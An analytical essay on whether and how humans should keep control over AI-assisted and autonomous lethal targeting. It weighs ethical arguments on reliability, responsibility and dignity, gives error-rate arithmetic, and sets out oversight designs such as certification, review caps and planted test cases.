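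Under Secretary Emil Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, might have 90 seconds to stop a missile from orbit, too little time for people to see, target and shoot it. He said Anthropic had accepted this point. If nobody has time to decide, even good human judgement can't help at that moment. But Michael's example is a missile with nobody aboard, so we can't infer much from it about whether a machine may select people as targets.

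The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a California judge found that this was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The litigation concerned the label and did not resolve the question of reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so outsiders have no record to check Amodei's claim against.

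Villar objects in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that the company's position treats a person's approval as the main safeguard, even when that approval is only nominal. If that is right, Anthropic's reason for its restriction also applies to some uses the restriction permits, because an unreliable model that draws up a list of targets is also dangerous when the officer approving the list cannot catch its mistakes.

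### If a machine would kill fewer civilians

The case against insisting on a human decision also starts from reliability. It runs like this:

1. In some operations, autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.
2. Requiring a human decision in those operations means giving up that improvement.
3. Armies should not accept avoidable civilian deaths unless a stronger reason requires it.
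4. So, without such a reason, requiring a human decision there is wrong.

Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the view that robots could follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that if they came to do so, there might even be a moral imperative to use them. He expected robots to reach that standard only in narrow, well-defined situations, and "not soon and not easily". A later defence, *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, likewise sets the standard at doing better than the average soldier, not at perfection.

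Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, asks what moral reason remains for adding a person if a system works as well or better without one. Suppose one officer targets a man because he is in enemy territory, wears a uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Another officer sets a base's defences to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two, provided the information is equally good. An operator's agreement may also be a weak independent check, because when operators wrongly distrust a system in testing, developers change the display or the training until the operators accept its correct answers.

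Each premise can be challenged. The first is about total deaths, and a lower error rate does not guarantee a lower total. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per strike but the army strikes three times as often, mistakes rise by half. The second assumes the army must choose between the soldier and the machine, but it could leave soldiers to decide and let a machine block strikes that look wrong.

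Philosophers disagree about the third premise. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that "better than humans" may be the wrong standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters, it is no excuse that other soldiers kill three. We expect soldiers never to kill civilians deliberately or negligently, even though many fall short. However, if a manufacturer has tested a machine thoroughly and a commander uses it as intended, neither is necessarily negligent when the machine makes a mistake.

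Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without simply counting deaths. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which specifies how reliable a system must be. For a robot that kills, they require the risk to enemy civilians to be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as technology feasibly allows. Similarly, a new dam exposes the village below to the new risk that it will burst, but the villagers still gain if floods would have drowned more of them without it.

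Sparrow doubts that civilians' preference for the safer weapon could justify its use. He argues that offering them a choice between robots and badly trained 19-year-olds with rifles is coercion, because the army threatens them either way. He seems right that a choice made under threat isn't consent, but if an attack is going to happen, that is no reason to impose the more dangerous option.

### Someone to answer for each death

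Sparrow's earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), makes the classic objection that does not depend on accuracy. It imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks who should be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could choose wrongly, and they could not predict what it would learn. The officer who launched it did not choose the target. Punishing a machine makes no sense. Yet in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death, and the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons.

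Simpson and Müller reply with one of Sparrow's own comparisons, to child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full blame, but the commander who armed the child is still responsible for the killings. The same holds for whoever sends out a machine that is not competent to choose targets.

They concede a narrower gap. Suppose that the best robot anyone can feasibly build attacks one civilian for every 100 fighters, and that regulators, engineers and commanders all do their jobs properly. Nobody is then to blame for the civilian deaths, just as nobody is to blame when a well-built bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The relatives would then know who was responsible, but they might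 still have no explanation for the deaths. A general who accepts responsibility for deaths that nobody could foresee is also more like an insurer covering a loss than a person at fault for it.

Putting a person in charge does not necessarily close the responsibility gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Sparrow noticed a similar problem with fighter pilots who must rely on software to tell friend from foe. A court martial could easily convict the officer who had 20 seconds for each target, but it would be punishing her for mistakes she could not have seen. Responsibility is therefore a reason for human control only when the person can affect the outcome.

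### The dignity of the person killed

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, thought that asking whether machines could follow the law of war was not enough. Heyns (2017) argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that the right to dignity also matters when a computer determines whether someone lives or dies. The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argues that a human being owes the target a considered decision before killing, and cannot hand that duty to an automated process. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that the campaign for a ban put dignity first because technical improvements are less likely to undermine that argument.

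In a 2016 paper, Sparrow tries to explain what the machine would violate. He draws on Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, so that what we do to him expresses an attitude towards him and not just towards the situation. If a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have decided that this man should die, and Sparrow compares such killing to exterminating vermin.

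Existing weapons complicate the argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow anticipated much of this. He grants that if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it may stand in the same relation to its victims as the missile officer does to the missile's victims.

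Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse hurts nobody, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and societies partly determine which acts do so. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people. His version of the dignity argument is therefore also contingent, but it depends on public attitudes instead of accuracy, and it would weaken if people became used to such weapons.

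The comparison with missiles can also be an argument against missiles. A drone commander who has watched a man for a week, knows his name and decides that he must die has at least attended to him as a person. The missile officer has not, and neither has an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds. If dignity requires that kind of attention, much killing by humans doesn't meet the requirement either. Sharkey (2018) notes that accounts of human dignity differ, so people who agree that it matters may disagree about these cases.

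### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two further objections in 2015. One is that nobody can turn moral judgement into a complete set of rules. This is a stronger objection to machines programmed with the laws of war, as Arkin envisaged, than to language models, which learn from examples. Their other objection is that even a machine that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a racist who joins a just war to kill people he hates, but attacks only lawful targets. Many people would think it wrong to send him, even though he kills the same people a decent soldier would have killed.

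But armies do not generally make lawful killing depend on motive. A conscript may fire because he fears prison, and few people think that this alone makes the shot wrong. The argument also seems to count against a driverless car that brakes for a child, since the car does not act out of concern for the child either. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap as resting on an incoherent assumption. If the machine really decides anything, it is hard to explain why it could not also have reasons or bear responsibility. Otherwise, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built it and sent it out.

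Purves and his colleagues also claim only that the lack of right reasons counts against using the weapon. Saving enough lives could outweigh it.

### Weighing lives without a score

Proportionality judgements cannot be checked against a set of correct answers, so superior accuracy cannot justify letting a machine weigh civilian lives. This may look like the most secure argument for human control, but it provides no evidence that people judge these cases well, because their accuracy cannot be measured either.

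The remaining argument for human control is about authority. Citizens and courts can demand that a commander defend a trade-off between lives, and can remove or punish a commander who defends it badly. Someone who can be held to account in this way should set the trade-off, even if a machine is better at everything that can be scored. A commander might do so by setting precise limits in advance, so this argument does not show that a person must approve each strike. Sparrow thinks the relevant concepts are too context-dependent for such limits. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on intention, rights and legitimacy, and on a wider set of moral responses that no list of rules captures. To the extent that he is right, someone will have to judge new cases as they arise.

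### A machine that cannot be questioned

Suppose soldiers in a year-long campaign would wrongly kill 100 civilians, and an autonomous system would wrongly kill 50 while achieving the same military results. Not even the system's developers can find out why it chose any particular person. The table applies each argument twice, first assuming the army knows the system would wrongly kill fewer civilians, and then assuming it doesn't know whether the system would do better or worse than soldiers.

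| Argument | Army knows that the machine halves wrongful deaths | Machine's advantage is severely uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, the contingent ground | Use the machine, unless the required standard is stricter | Keep people in charge for now |
| Lives saved | Use the machine | First premise unproven |
| Simpson and Müller's fair sharing of risk | Use it if no safer option is feasible and the risk falls for those exposed | Condition not met |
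| Responsibility | Reject it unless someone can properly answer for the deaths | Blame whoever uses it without adequate tests |
| Dignity | Do not let it choose people | Same answer |
| Right reasons | An objection that 50 lives might outweigh | Same objection, with less to outweigh it |
| Authority over values | People must set the trade-offs | People must also decide how much caution to apply |

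An absolute objection based on dignity is consistent, but its defender must accept 50 more wrongful deaths so that humans make all the decisions. Those 50 people also had dignity, and a civilian who wants the safer weapon is not obviously asking for less respect. The objection is easier to defend on behalf of the enemy soldiers whom the machine deliberately targets, since halving mistakes about civilians may not benefit them.

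Deciding which deaths were "wrongful" also takes some human judgement. Investigators need only find out who a misidentified farmer was to count his death. But somebody must decide what was excessive before they can count civilians who died in an excessive attack on a real military target, so the machine's performance on those deaths can be judged only by a standard that people have chosen.

It is less clear how much an army loses when it cannot question the machine, because people often do not know why they acted, as Kovite (2019) argues in *I, Black Box*. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. Asked why, they mentioned the box or their mothers, but never the words. Kovite also describes an American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Before the attack, someone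 in the aircraft asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person on the ground answered that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. That answer assumed they were not civilians, which was the point in question.

Questioning a person has some value even when the answer is unreliable. An investigator can compare the answer with the evidence, and the duty to answer may make people more careful beforehand. At Kunduz, the question exposed a weak argument, although nobody acted on it. This opportunity is lost when a machine cannot explain its choice. The loss matters most for the relatives in Sparrow's argument, because an error rate does not explain why this particular person died.

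Now suppose that the figure of 50 is only a best estimate and that the machine might wrongly kill 200 in a new region. On Ellsberg's rule, with equal weights on the best estimate and the worst case, the machine scores 125, which is worse than the soldiers' 100. More generally, if *w* is the weight on the best estimate, the machine has the lower score only if

50*w* + 200(1 − *w*) < 100,

so *w* must be more than two thirds.

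Caution favours people only if their record is better understood than the machine's. The calculation above treats the soldiers' toll as known, but estimates of how often people misidentify civilians vary widely. If the soldiers' toll might be anything from 100 to 300, with 100 as the best estimate, the same rule with equal weights gives them a score of 200, which makes the machine preferable again.

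### Who has to prove it?

Arkin places the burden of proof on autonomous weapons. He supported a moratorium until they met international standards, and later wrote that he would not oppose a ban if they could not reduce civilian casualties. His opponents could support the moratorium for different reasons.

There is a good case for this allocation because civilians have not agreed to the new risk and cannot test the weapon, while the army and its suppliers control the data. But if the machine would halve wrongful deaths, each year of waiting means 50 avoidable deaths in the example. The army can reduce that number by running the system on real cases without letting it fire.

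Proving that a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would still take careful work. Suppose soldiers strike the wrong target 10% of the time and the machine 5%. Researchers would need about 430 strikes or proposed strikes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to establish who was at every site, and the result might not hold in the next war.

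A system that shoots at incoming missiles should face a lighter burden of proof than one that looks for fighters in a town, because engineers can test the missile defence on a range. Someone who proposes a human check because it saves lives also owes evidence that it does. Someone who proposes it for the sake of dignity or responsibility doesn't need that evidence, but should say how many additional deaths the principle could justify.

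### Mistakes that repeat

A machine can make as many mistakes as soldiers on average and still be more likely to fail catastrophically. Suppose that in 10,000 strikes, soldiers choose the wrong target 5% of the time and their errors are independent. They will make about 500 mistakes, and almost certainly between 400 and 600. Now suppose a machine has a one in ten chance of a hidden flaw that makes it choose the wrong target half the time, and makes no mistakes without the flaw. It also makes 500 mistakes on average, but the actual number will be either zero or about 5,000. An army that wants to avoid catastrophe should prefer the soldiers.

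Repetition can also make a flaw easier to find and correct. If investigators notice it after 1,000 strikes and stop the machine, the expected number of mistakes falls from 500 to 50. Engineers can then correct every copy at once, whereas no training course can correct every soldier at once. This advantage disappears if nobody investigates who died. Simpson and Müller compare such weapons with a malaria drug that sometimes causes hallucinations. Regulators cannot judge whether the drug is acceptably safe from one patient's hallucination, so they need figures for everyone who took it. An army that keeps no such figures cannot know whether a wrongful strike was an isolated error or one of many caused by the same flaw.

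Repeated errors may also fall on the same people. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, reducing expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 by making one million people five times as likely to die. Many people would reject the second policy because it sacrifices some for the safety of others. A targeting system that mistakes farm tools for rifles could similarly halve deaths across a country while raising them in its farming villages. The lower national total would not justify the system to those villagers, and on Simpson and Müller's principle the army should not use it there.

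Human mistakes can also have a common cause, because soldiers share orders, prejudices and databases. A rule that permits 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant affects every officer who follows it. In Minab, several reviewers apparently relied on the same outdated database entry. So whether machine errors are worse depends on how many strikes share a cause, how quickly someone finds it, and who is in danger until then.

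## What form of human control does the evidence support?

The harm from a repeated mistake depends on how soon someone finds it, and armies can look for mistakes at several stages. They decide whether to field a system, and they test it and limit its targets, area and hours of operation. Someone then launches it, and may also approve each target, call off an attack or investigate the result. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, urges Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The effect of such a law would depend on which stages it covers, because people know different things at each.

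### What people can know at each stage

| Stage | What people can know | Time available | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to field a system | Its purpose and its record elsewhere | Months or years | Which wars and enemies it will meet |
| Testing and certification | Error rates in the conditions tested | Weeks or months | Whether real conditions will match |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | The terrain, recent traffic, who usually lives there | Hours or days | What changes once the limits are in place |
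| Launch | The latest intelligence on the area | Seconds in air defence, otherwise minutes or hours | What the weapon will find |
| Approval of each target | Whatever the data show about this person or object | Seconds to days | Identity, intent and errors in shared data |
| Power to abort | Late changes, if the camera and radio link work | Seconds or minutes | Whether the operator will notice in time |
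| Review afterwards | Who was there, if investigators can find out | Weeks or years | Missing evidence, and what would have happened without the strike |

People have the most time to decide on an attack when they know least about the particular target. US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which staffs usually plan 24 to 96 hours ahead, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets found during an operation. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect a large war to push more targets into the dynamic category, because enemy vehicles will move after staffs have planned attacks on them. Officers would then have less time for each approval.

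Reviewers have more time after a strike, but INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that they may see its effects only through the data systems that led to it. If an army tracks a phone to the wrong man and kills him, the phone will go silent just as it would have if he had been a fighter, so the silence won't reveal the mistake.

### Late overrides and early limits

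Political debate focuses on approving each target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that such approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Santoro (2026) goes further in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, calling late overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors.

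Santoro, a management professor, imagines troops who know only that a threat involves a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the troops look for cues, such as whether the van is moving in a way that is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress. Santoro gives a similar answer to people who say combat is too novel for machines, arguing that if a model with extensive training data cannot handle a situation, one operator with seconds to decide probably can't either.

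Any way of deciding about vans will also miss some threats and kill some innocent people. Santoro thinks the armed forces should set the balance between these errors when they design the system, so that it doesn't vary with who is on duty. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, instead of second-guessing each decision.

This argument rests on reasoning rather than new data, but experiments on overrides mostly support its pessimistic conclusion, since few groups of reviewers corrected more errors than they introduced. The argument is weaker when the operator has information the system lacks, for example that the patrol hired this van in the morning to deliver water.

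Deciding in advance what balance of errors to accept also settles only the question of values. It gives the army a strike threshold, but in an unfamiliar district there may be nobody who can tell which side of it a case falls on. Watching a whole system is hard too. INSS has proposed a scale of autonomy that lists passive monitoring as a risk for supervisors and enforced review cycles as a safeguard.

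Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot, had already proposed moving control to an earlier stage in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). The proposal would replace meaningful human control with two layers of "meaningful human certification". First, a senior decision maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Second, the weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. A Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building passes this test. At the time, Cummings thought that no machine-learning system could pass it for moving or unexpected targets, and that people should keep identifying and attacking those targets for the time being.

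Two accidents that Cummings describes show why both layers matter. In 1994 American fighter pilots over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A weapon that could identify helicopters better than the pilots might not have fired. In 1999 a satellite-guided American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. Testing the bomb would not have revealed this error. Cummings also doubts that the power to abort a strike would help much. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, but a stressed pilot has only moments to interpret them.

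Cummings admits that certification is limited because engineers do not know how to test machine-learning systems for conditions that nobody foresaw. A certificate therefore covers ordinary risk in the conditions tested, but not severe uncertainty. Davidovic makes the related objection that judgement during development and testing can be so remote from a strike that it no longer helps to explain it. When a language-model agent breaks an order into sub-goals and revises its plan as events unfold, the developers' and the commander's intentions may both fail to explain why it picked one truck over another.

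Davidovic's objection counts against late approval too. In one of Davidovic's examples, a prosecutor signs charges against an innocent man because a police officer left the man's video-supported alibi out of the evidence. A military officer who approves a target from evidence that an agent has selected is in the prosecutor's position. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, likewise argue that by the time a human is asked for approval, algorithms may already have made the important decisions.

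Some questions cannot be settled at the design stage. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may split a coalition or lose the cooperation of a town whose people supply intelligence. No fixed rule settles whether a strike is wise, and the answer may change from week to week.

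It makes sense, then, for people to make each decision at the stage when they have the knowledge for it. Commanders and lawyers can set the acceptable balance of errors in advance, along with limits on targets, place and time. Human approval of individual targets is most useful when the approver has information the machine lacks, or when the machine is operating in conditions it wasn't tested in, provided the approver has the time and means to find out more. A naval gun firing at missiles over open sea seldom needs approval for each target.

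### Making a late check more useful

Software can save officers' time by handling clear cases and referring doubtful ones to them. Lowrance and colleagues designed a controller with two inputs, the classifier's confidence and the level of risk the commander accepts, which the commander sets with a knob. People verify every step when both are low. When both are high, software does everything except the final authorisation, which a person always gives.

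Lowrance and colleagues left testing this design to future work. The design is most likely to fail after a distribution shift, for instance when a network trained on vehicles in the open in summer must recognise half-hidden ones in winter. If the network's confidence stays high, the controller will refer too few cases. Engineers could reduce this problem by also referring any image that differs much from the training data. Outside war, passing a language model's least confident answers to people has barely improved accuracy, because people found those questions hard too.

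An officer who receives a doubtful case needs to see the evidence behind it. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations that 49 specialists helped write, suggests displaying the data points that led the system to a target. Talbert adds that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, officers will approve by default. In the Israeli experiments that Schneier describes, explanations made soldiers less averse to the machine, but that does not mean the soldiers became better at catching its errors.

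Talbert would also hide the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, but would show the recommendation from the start. Medical researchers have tested a stricter version, in which people record a judgement before seeing any advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed less often with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers immediately did marginally better.

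*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with doctors, also suggests that making a judgement before seeing the AI's opinion can reduce accuracy. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they consulted it first, while the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. A blind first judgement is therefore most worthwhile when an officer has separate information or the machine has become unreliable. It also gives the army a record of how often its officers are right without help.

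Some armies might prefer a second officer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested a similar arrangement, in which a person or an AI read a scan first and a radiologist then confirmed or changed the result. The odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, probably because it made more initial mistakes (19% against 15%).

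A minimum review time works only if officers have enough time to review every target. Four officers who spend ten minutes on each target can review 24 an hour. If software nominates 60 an hour, the queue grows by 36 an hour and reaches 360 after ten hours, which is 15 hours' work. The officers will be under pressure to rush their reviews. A cap of 24 nominations an hour prevents the queue and also limits the total harm from strikes that are each lawful. However, it makes the ranking of targets more important, because officers never see those below the cut-off.

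The AutoPractices Project's recommendation to limit the speed of decisions is based on expert opinion. The closest experiments are civilian ones reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues, in which researchers made the AI respond slowly or give advice only on request. People relied on the AI less and performed better, but needed more time. The simulated drone missions showed that extra time is of little use to an officer who has no further information to examine.

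An army can test whether particular officers are an effective check on a machine's recommendations by mixing cases with known answers, and no weapon connected, into their queue. It can then measure the share of wrong recommendations the officers reverse and the share of right ones they reverse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of people using AI advice on market listings, calls these reversals corrective and detrimental overrides, respectively.

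The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If officers catch 8 of 20, their true rate could be from about 20% to 60%, whereas catching 40 of 100 narrows the range to about 31–50%. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake that testers have thought of. To find targets that the software misses altogether, Lowrance and colleagues suggest that analysts search some images without cues from the AI.

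Telling officers which planted errors they missed would also give them feedback they rarely get from real strikes. The evidence for training in general is promising but thin, since the West Point cadets were not randomly assigned to their education.

### A ranking system moves to a new city

Suppose an army has software that uses phone records, informants' reports and drone video to rank men by how likely they are to be fighters. In the city where engineers built and tested it, 90% of the top-ranked men were fighters. The army now wants to use it in another city.

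The army must first decide whether to use the software there at all. The AutoPractices Project warns against assuming that a system will work elsewhere when its training data come mainly from one region. The army therefore treats the old certificate as void and runs the software for a month without striking anyone based on its output. Investigators use other means to find out who 200 of the top-ranked men are. They identify 105 fighters and 45 civilians, and cannot determine which the remaining 50 are. The software's scores still average 90%. Most of the civilians are shopkeepers who phone the militia because it taxes their shops.

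The share of fighters could be anywhere from 105 to 155 out of 200, even if the sample is perfectly representative. The table gives the chance that a man is a fighter at each end of this range. The second row assumes an officer who cancels 40% of wrong recommendations and 3% of right ones. The third row replaces the officer with a second source that confirms 80% of fighters and 10% of civilians, and whose errors are unrelated to the software's.

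| Basis for the strike | If all 50 are fighters | If all 50 are civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Ranking and an officer's approval | 84.8% | 64.1% |
| Ranking and confirmation by a second source | 96.5% | 89.8% |

The ranking alone does not meet the earlier strike threshold of 80%, even on the most favourable assumption. Adding an officer's judgement is enough only if most of the 50 are fighters, and the officer's rates may have come from tests in the old city. Adding a second source is enough whether or not most are fighters, so the army can require one without guessing how many are. This rule would fail if the second source were an informant whose reports had already gone into the ranking.

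The commander restricts the software to the districts in the trial, excludes men whose only link to the militia is phone calls, and requires a second source for everyone else. A cap keeps nominations to a number the officers can review. For each man, an officer reads the underlying reports and records a judgement before seeing how the software ranked him. The legal adviser can usefully ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence the army holds independently of the AI, a question suggested by a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The article also proposes a second authority for strikes with high expected civilian harm. A policy adviser may still object, perhaps because the man is negotiating a local truce. If the strike goes ahead, the drone crew watches the house and aborts if a family arrives.

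Six weeks later the militia changes its phones. The second source had been confirming about 60% of the nominations and now confirms 30%. The army had decided beforehand to suspend the software if the figure fell below 45%, so an operator switches it off. This is the kind of monitoring Santoro has in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to judge individual doubtful cases.

Investigators visit past strike sites where they can, and record a dead man's status as unknown if they cannot establish it. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for records that support independent review, not just internal record keeping. Bode (2026) adds that control during use depends on documentation and feedback that connect it to the earlier stages. Here, that means telling the developers about the shopkeepers. Once they have retrained the software, its old error rates no longer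 apply, so the army should repeat the trial. The article in The Cove also recommends a new legal review whenever a model changes.

### Delay, and what armed forces say about it

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from outside war, and several of them take time.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Referring doubtful cases | Civilian question-answering; an untested military design | Delays only the referred cases |
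| Showing source data | Soldiers' trust in a replica targeting system | Adds reading time |
| Human judgement first | Doctors and veterinary radiologists | No added time for the radiologists |
| Minimum times and volume caps | Civilian tests of delayed advice; expert opinion on targeting | Slows operations directly |
| Planted test cases | Civilian laboratory studies | Takes up some of the officers' time |
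| Training | Cadets compared with civilians | Takes time before operations |

Military writers object most strongly to delay in fast, complex combat. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that delays caused by humans will tend to severely degrade a system's performance. Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day in a large war, and an enemy launcher may fire while a strike on it awaits review. They would therefore let commanders accept more risk when their troops are in danger of being overrun.

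Others reply that software has already saved the time a human review would take. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that AI tools can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. If software cuts ten hours of preparation to one minute, adding a ten-minute review still leaves the process 98% shorter than before. That is a good answer for a single target but not for a thousand. Twenty officers would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 targets at ten minutes each, so the army would have to find more reviewers, strike fewer targets or examine them less closely.

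Talbert accepts that some safeguards must give way in missile defence, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, but would keep them for deliberate strikes. Many deliberate strikes can wait for further checking. For example, a building that has been on a target list for ten years will usually still be there an hour later.
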